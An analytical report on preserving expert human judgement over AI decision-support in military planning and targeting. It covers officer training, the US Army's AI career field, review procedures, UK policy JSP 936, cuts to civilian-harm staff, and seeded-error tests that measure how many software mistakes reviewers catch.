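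Hochfellner (2026) writes in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that officer courses in operational art, the skill of turning strategic aims into coordinated military action, are not yet systematically designed to develop competence with AI. He proposes planning exercises supported by simulation, with compulsory periods of reflection to reduce automation bias and strengthen independent judgement. For Australia, *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* recommends teaching AI and data reasoning at every rank, using decision-support tools in exercises and sending some officers on postgraduate courses.

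These proposals come with no results from trying them. They would also need time in courses that are already crowded. The Naval Academy's three hours on celestial navigation show how little time a subject may get even after a service's leaders have declared it essential.

### AI officers and career fields

Armies can also give some of this knowledge to specialists. According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, trials under AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, introduced an "AI officer" to supervise algorithmic decisions during operations. There is little public evidence about this post. *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a British government account from August 2024, describes drones that helped a human operator find and destroy ground targets. It also describes a team that retrained the AI models and installed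 them on the drones, but it does not mention an AI officer. Neither account reports results that would show how well the post worked.

The US Army has gone further and created a career field, 49B, for officers in AI and machine learning. DefenseScoop reported that the Army established it on 31 October 2025. Officers with at least a few years' service could apply in January and early February 2026, and those selected were due to change field by 1 October. The Army has not said how many it wants. The Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* describes a phased introduction, so by December 2026 it was too early to know what difference these officers make.

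Officers in the Army's new AI career field will receive graduate-level training in building and deploying AI systems, according to *Army creates new AI-focused career field for officers* (Slayton, 2026). Their tasks include speeding up battlefield decisions and making supply networks more efficient. These officers can tell a commander that a detection model was not trained on images of snow, or that a supplier changed it last week. But the job as the Army describes it is mostly to bring AI into use, and officers whose careers depend on doing so may be slow to advise a commander to switch it off. If the Army also wants them to challenge the software, it should include that in their duties and reward them for it.

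A 49B officer also cannot replace an image analyst, because a degree in machine learning does not teach anyone to recognise a launcher. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* cites research at Finland's National Defence University that recommends both specialist officers and broader AI literacy among all military leaders. Without that literacy, the rest of the staff may leave every doubt about the software to one specialist, who cannot always be on duty.

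The career field also takes officers away from other work. An intelligence officer who transfers brings experience to the new post but leaves a gap in the old one. The Army avoided creating such gaps in June 2025 by commissioning several technology executives, including some from Meta and Palantir, directly into the reserves as lieutenant colonels to act as senior advisers. This brings in technical knowledge quickly, but the advisers have not spent years in a headquarters, and such advisers might have to criticise the Maven system, which Palantir supplies.

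### Smaller headquarters and the supply of experts

A strong military argument supports the proposal in War on the Rocks to cut the people who produce information and keep those who can challenge it. A smaller headquarters is harder for enemy drones and long-range missiles to find because it needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals. A large headquarters may teach its junior officers well, but that is of little use if a missile destroys it on the first day of fighting. Army planners are already redesigning command posts to be dispersed and mobile, partly because of what Ukrainian forces have learned about surviving such attacks.

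The article acknowledges that a small staff may struggle if it loses a section chief or its network. It also warns that after cutting staff too far, a force may find that its officers trust polished output they cannot easily check and lose the habit of planning without machines. Both risks concern officers now in post, but a force also has to work out where their successors will come from.

The number of junior posts it needs follows from a simple calculation. Suppose it needs *C* officers who can challenge the software, and each serves *T* years in that role. It must then replace *C*/*T* of them every year. If a share *p* of juniors reaches the required standard after *d* years in junior posts, and nobody leaves early, the number of junior posts must be

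*J* = *Cd* / (*Tp*)

A force needs 900 junior posts to sustain 300 expert officers if one junior in five becomes an expert after six years and each expert then serves for ten years. If cuts leave it with 400 junior posts and nothing else changes, it can eventually sustain only about 133 experts.

Supporters of smaller headquarters can answer that better teaching could raise *p*, that better pay could persuade experts to stay longer, and that many of the old junior posts taught very little. War on the Rocks argues that collecting data and assembling briefings take up many staff hours without requiring judgement. However, the captain in the fuel example found the flaws in the estimate while collecting data. The disagreement is therefore largely about which junior tasks teach judgement, and a force could investigate that before cutting the posts.

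A force could also keep jobs for learning at a home base instead of in a command post that an enemy can hit. Junior officers there could receive the same reports as the forward headquarters, make their own estimates, and compare them with the software's estimates and with what happened. They would also be a reserve if the headquarters lost people. The main cost would be their salaries, and they would not experience the pressure of working at the forward headquarters. Macaskill, the retired SEAL commander, was unsure whether military institutions can develop the instincts of combat veterans before the next war, so junior officers should probably spend some of their time forward as well.

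War on the Rocks recommends that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for smaller staffs. This is a sensible way to find out how fast such a staff works and how it copes with losses, but a trial of a year or two would end long before any shortage of experts appeared. The Pentagon could get an early indication by having junior officers in the testbed and in a conventional headquarters solve the same planning problems unaided, one at the start of the trial and one at the end. If both groups improved equally, the objection that smaller staffs would lead to a shortage of experts would be much weaker.

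### A year of practice for one planning cell

The schedule below is an example for a cell of 12 officers who normally use AI to draft estimates and courses of action. No study has established that its intervals are right.

| When | Practice | Hours per officer per year |
|---|---|---|
| First six weeks in post | Newcomers write their estimates by hand | Part of normal work |
| Every week, for 46 weeks | Each officer writes a short estimate before opening the software's version, then checks both against events | 46 |
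| Ten months of the year | Half-day session with sound and flawed recommendations | 40 |
| Three times a year | One-day planning exercise with AI off | 24 |
| Once a year | Three-day field exercise with AI first fed bad data, then switched off, and a hidden safety team | 36 |
| Twice a year | One day on how the current software fails, including recent updates | 16 |
| Start and end of the year | Unaided planning test | 8 |

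The total is 170 hours per officer, or about 9 per cent of a working year of 1,800 hours. The total for the whole cell is 2,040 hours, so the commander would need slightly more than one additional officer to get the same work done. The cell would recover some of that time if the practice prevented serious mistakes, but nobody can yet say how much.

The weekly estimate is probably the best value because it is short, uses real work and gives the officer feedback within days. It is also the easiest practice to continue during a war. The three-day exercise costs more per session, but it is the only one that tests whether the cell can plan when its members are tired and the data are wrong.

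The commander can use the two unaided tests to adjust the rest of the training. The tests should use different problems of similar difficulty, and someone from outside the cell should mark them. If the officers' scores hold steady, the commander can try cutting some sessions the following year. If experienced officers' scores fall, they need more time with the software off. Newcomers who don't improve may need more than six weeks of working by hand.

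## Review procedures that give expert judgement effect

A well-trained officer can still approve a bad recommendation if they see the software's answer before forming their own, the age of its data is unclear or they have only a minute to decide. Armed forces can reduce these problems by setting procedures for handling each recommendation. Researchers have tested few such procedures in a headquarters, so most of the evidence comes from accidents, official practice and other professions.

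### Before the decision

Reviewers can record their own estimate before they see the software's. In the wooded valley, the analyst would study the image, write "probably a timber lorry" and only then see the label "missile launcher". This guards against anchoring and makes the analyst assess the situation first, as Klein's fire commanders did. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool, either giving a provisional answer first or seeing the AI's answer from the start. Those who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure may therefore replace some automation bias with algorithm aversion. Those who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so a headquarters could send every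 disagreement to a second analyst.

The analyst also needs to know where the recommendation came from. Otherwise old data can look new, and repeated reports can look independent. A useful display would show the dates of the image and the database entry, group reports that share a source, and show what the confidence score covers. The Minab strike is the main evidence for this, because an analyst's remark about the school was in a tool with no link to the targeting database.

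Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, list six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. These include understanding the system well enough to know the provenance and quality of its information, having time to decide, and being free to choose among all the available courses of action. They also discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy policy and has little influence. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, write about decisions to go to war, but their advice also applies here. They want "integrators", the people who fit software into an organisation, to make sure users can interpret and question its output.

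Independent verification addresses software errors that a reviewer would otherwise repeat. The Australian gunners' manual check of computed firing data is an example. It shows that an army will accept some delay for a check, but it does not show how many errors the check catches.

Two analysts catch more wrong labels between them when they work independently. If each misses 40 per cent of wrong labels and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If the second analyst sees the first one's verdict and adopts it half the time, that rises to 28 per cent. Analysts with the same training who look at the same picture will probably both miss more than 16 per cent, even when they work separately.

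The time allowed for a review should depend on what is at stake rather than on the length of the queue. A recommendation to photograph a vehicle again may need a minute, while one to bomb a building where people may be sleeping could need days. Otherwise, reviewers who fall behind will approve recommendations they have not checked, like the ten reviewers who had time for only 240 of their 1,000. More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check and checks it, which the adviser on the Vincennes failed to do.

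### Advisers, refusals and records

Some of the relevant expertise belongs to people outside the targeting staff. According to an article on AI targeting in War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser judge whether a strike would comply with international law and a policy adviser judge whether it is wise. In the article's hypothetical example, the law would allow an air force to kill an enemy commander who is in secret ceasefire talks. A legal adviser alone might clear that strike. No experiment seems to measure how many bad strikes either adviser prevents, so the case for them rests on the different questions they answer.

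Advisers are useful only if they can give unwelcome advice. The Intercept (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's Pentagon had fired the military's top lawyers. The dismissals give junior lawyers a reason to worry about objecting, though they are not evidence that any headquarters lawyer changed their advice.

The same worry may keep reviewers quiet when they notice a mistake. A protected right to refuse would let a reviewer reject a recommendation without harm to their career. A superior could still overrule the refusal, but would have to do so in writing and take responsibility for the decision. Rejecting should also take no more effort than approving, since extra effort discouraged corrections in the labelling experiment. Protection could encourage needless refusals, so the headquarters should track how many sound recommendations its reviewers reject, without punishing anyone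 for a single mistake.

Logs help investigators establish what went wrong after a mistaken decision. War on the Rocks gives the example of the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, in which investigators reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. When a decision involves a software recommendation, investigators would also need the program version, the data it used, the reviewer's first estimate, the sources the reviewer opened, the time spent and the reason for the decision. Software can record most of this automatically.

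Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes that independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. Such boards should also examine a random sample of approvals that seemed to go well, because they would otherwise miss some failures, such as unreported deaths.

### What Britain's JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence has turned several of these ideas into policy. Its *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers AI across the ministry, including software that develops courses of action. It uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for recommended practice.

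Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). This officer makes sure the organisation has proper checks on its AI, gives competent people clear duties and manages trade-offs between ethical risk and military effectiveness. The organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, an annual statement with evidence that auditors can check.

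Large or ethically risky projects should have an Ethics Manager and a source of independent assurance. Their tasks include checking that the project has taken appropriate legal advice, which every project must seek at the start. Organisations must make people of any rank feel safe to discuss an AI system's problems, although the policy does not explicitly state a right to refuse a particular recommendation. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

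The policy requires higher-level approval for riskier uses of AI. The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or exceptionally a minister, decides on uses with a critical ethical risk, while a single organisation can approve uses with a moderate or minor risk. These approvals cover a project or a type of use, not each strike.

The risk rating is set on the assumption that the planned controls work as intended. A targeting program could therefore receive a lower rating, and so an easier approval, because one of its controls is a human reviewer whose performance nobody has measured. Senior leaders must have evidence for their decisions about risk, but the policy does not require this evidence to include a test of the reviewers.

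The provisions that bear most directly on individual decisions are mostly recommendations. Where AI advises an operator, the project "should" identify other sources of information and where they come from. Models "should" give measures of uncertainty that users can understand. When AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert "should" carry out additional checks. An organisation could therefore meet many of the compulsory requirements without an expert checking a particular AI recommendation. This is partly because one policy has to cover everything from personnel software to weapons, and British forces have separate rules for targeting.

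The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its account of the first year, describes its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. Seventeen organisations had appointed a RAISO, but some relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs. RAISOs do not test systems or take part in operations, so one is unlikely to be present when a commander approves a strike. The report summarises the organisations' own statements about themselves, so it is weak evidence that the checks take place.

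A handbook that the ministry's Defence AI Centre published in 2026 gives developers more practical help. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, explains that it includes templates for "model cards" and "system cards", short documents that record a program's purpose, performance, risks and limits. An investigator could learn from them what the developers knew about the software, but not what a reviewer did with its recommendation.

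### Expertise on paper

The United States hired many specialists in civilian harm and then lost most of them. A 2022 plan set out 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce such harm, and the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for such programmes.

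Some of these specialists mapped where people lived and which power or water systems they relied on, so that a commander could foresee a strike's wider effects. Red teams challenged the assumptions behind a target. Other specialists examined reports of civilian deaths after strikes and passed on the lessons. These specialists supplied much of the independent information and feedback that people reviewing AI recommendations need.

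The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published a review of the plan in May 2026. It found real progress up to February 2025, when the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives (an appendix lists only six). But the Pentagon had fully met none of them by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish.

Some of the problems predated the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department said they had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee in charge did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and it tracked actions with a tool in which organisations reported their own progress. An official told the inspectors that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior officers, replied that it had verified the reports from the commands, but the inspectors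 could not confirm this because officials had denied them access to the tool.

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army Secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the programme's main centre of expertise. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, yet much of the programme had already stopped:

- The steering committee, which had met seven times since 2022, had not met between December 2024 and September 2025.
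- The Army stopped funding a data platform that was due to enter use in October 2025. It would have stored reports of harm and lessons from them in a standard form.
- Specialists left or moved to other jobs, and an official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

Citing an unreleased Pentagon report, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Such a tool might help nine people get through more reports, but far fewer people remain to check its work.

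The policy on civilian harm remained in force throughout, and the centre remained open. The under secretary for policy told the inspectors that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed a responsible official and the centre had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General disagreed because the law also requires the official and the centre to carry out particular tasks. Their dispute shows that an organisation can have a policy, a named official and an office but lack the people and tools to do the work.

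The review drew criticism from both sides. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that restructuring had caused some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and that by August 2026 the criticism seemed likely to bring part of it back.

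The review did not examine AI or count casualties, so it cannot show that the cuts caused any deaths. But it does give reason to be wary of assurances based on job titles. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the war with Iran, told senators that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had assessed the reports over the weekend and linked only the Minab strike to American forces. That finding may be correct, but Just Security says it contradicts other reporting, and a weekend is little time to assess so many cases.

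### Why override rates mislead

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are catching mistakes, but the override rate does not show this. That rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, of which 12 were wrong and 8 were sound. Both report an override rate of 2 per cent. If the first received 15 wrong recommendations in total and the second received 100, the first let 3 errors through and the second let through 88.

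A low override rate can mean that the system's recommendations are good or that reviewers are passive, while a high rate can mean that the recommendations are poor or that reviewers distrust good advice. If commanders set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test avoids this problem by planting known mistakes among the recommendations and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their security staff in a similar way. Their X-ray software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it.

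In a headquarters, experts would write the false recommendations, and a second group would confirm that each was wrong and that a competent reviewer could work out why. Reviewers would know that such tests take place but not which recommendations were false. Someone outside the team would keep a list of the false recommendations and block any that a reviewer approved, well before they could become orders. If nobody can guarantee that these will be blocked, the test should use a copy of the workflow with no connection to real weapons.

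Suppose the reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, or 60 per cent. If *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives 0.60 ± 0.068, or about 53 to 67 per cent. The interval covers only the luck involved in testing 200 errors. It would be wider if a few very good or very poor reviewers handled most of them. For one person who caught 12 of 20, it would run from about 39 to 81 per cent, which is too wide for ranking individuals.

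The average can also hide a serious weakness. The 120 catches might divide as follows:

| Planted error | Caught, out of 50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry with the label "launcher" | 48 | 96% |
| Weapon unsuited to the weather | 32 | 64% |
| Database entry years out of date | 22 | 44% |
| Civilians missing from the estimate | 18 | 36% |

These reviewers need someone who knows where civilians are, or a display that shows the age of each entry, far more than they need extra practice with vehicles.

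The test must also count mistaken rejections. If the same reviewers saw 800 correct recommendations and rejected 40, they mistakenly rejected 5 per cent. They were then 12 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, so their review would raise accuracy if the software is right less than about 92 per cent of the time.

A headquarters can use the result to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose investigators confirm that reviewers caught 30 real mistakes in a month. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of mistakes, there were about 50 (30/0.6), and they missed about 20. The ends of the interval give a range of about 15 to 26 missed. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Experts can plant only errors they have thought of, so the true number missed may be higher.

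Planting too many errors makes reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target object missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A test with 200 errors among 1,000 recommendations could mislead for the same reason. Planting 200 errors at a rate of one in a hundred would require 20,000 recommendations. A headquarters that handles 1,000 a day would need 20 days, but one that handles 50 a day would need more than a year, so small headquarters would have to pool their results.

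### The cost in speed

These checks take time, and an enemy can use that time to move a launcher or fire it. A force that reviews each target for half an hour may lose to one that approves targets in seconds. War on the Rocks accepts much of this objection, arguing that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also benefit fully from AI, because existing reviews were not designed for a thousand strikes a day. It proposes redesigning oversight, with allied governments agreeing now on which judgements must stay with people.

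Review procedures can concentrate expert time on the recommendations where it matters most. Ten reviewers working 12 hours have 7,200 minutes in total. If 140 of the day's 1,000 recommendations involve possible civilians, old data or conflicting sources, a half-hour check of each takes 4,200 minutes. A two-minute look at each of the other 860 takes 1,720 minutes, and full checks on a random 40 of those take another 1,200. The total is 7,120 minutes, which the ten reviewers can manage.

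This plan depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the software's data do not show that families have moved into a building, it may class the building as routine. The random checks would reveal such mistakes only slowly. If 2 per cent of routine recommendations were wrong, 40 checks a day would include fewer than one error a day on average, so it might take weeks to see a pattern. The force should therefore begin with a broad definition of difficult cases and narrow it only as evidence builds up.

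Some checks need not slow an attack. Staff can examine a fixed target, such as a barracks, months before a war and then check only for changes on the day of the attack. The building in Minab had been in the database for years, so staff could have checked it properly without slowing operations. When a launcher is about to fire, the commander can act on a shorter check and have someone review the decision the next day.

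A War on the Rocks article also suggests using AI as a red team that constantly looks for legal, ethical and strategic flaws in the recommendations. This could be fast, and might flag an old date that a tired officer would miss. But the red-team program may miss the same errors as the first program, and reviewers may become less careful because they assume it has checked everything. The article also warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A force can test the red-team program by giving it to half its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each group catches, how many sound recommendations each rejects and how long each takes.
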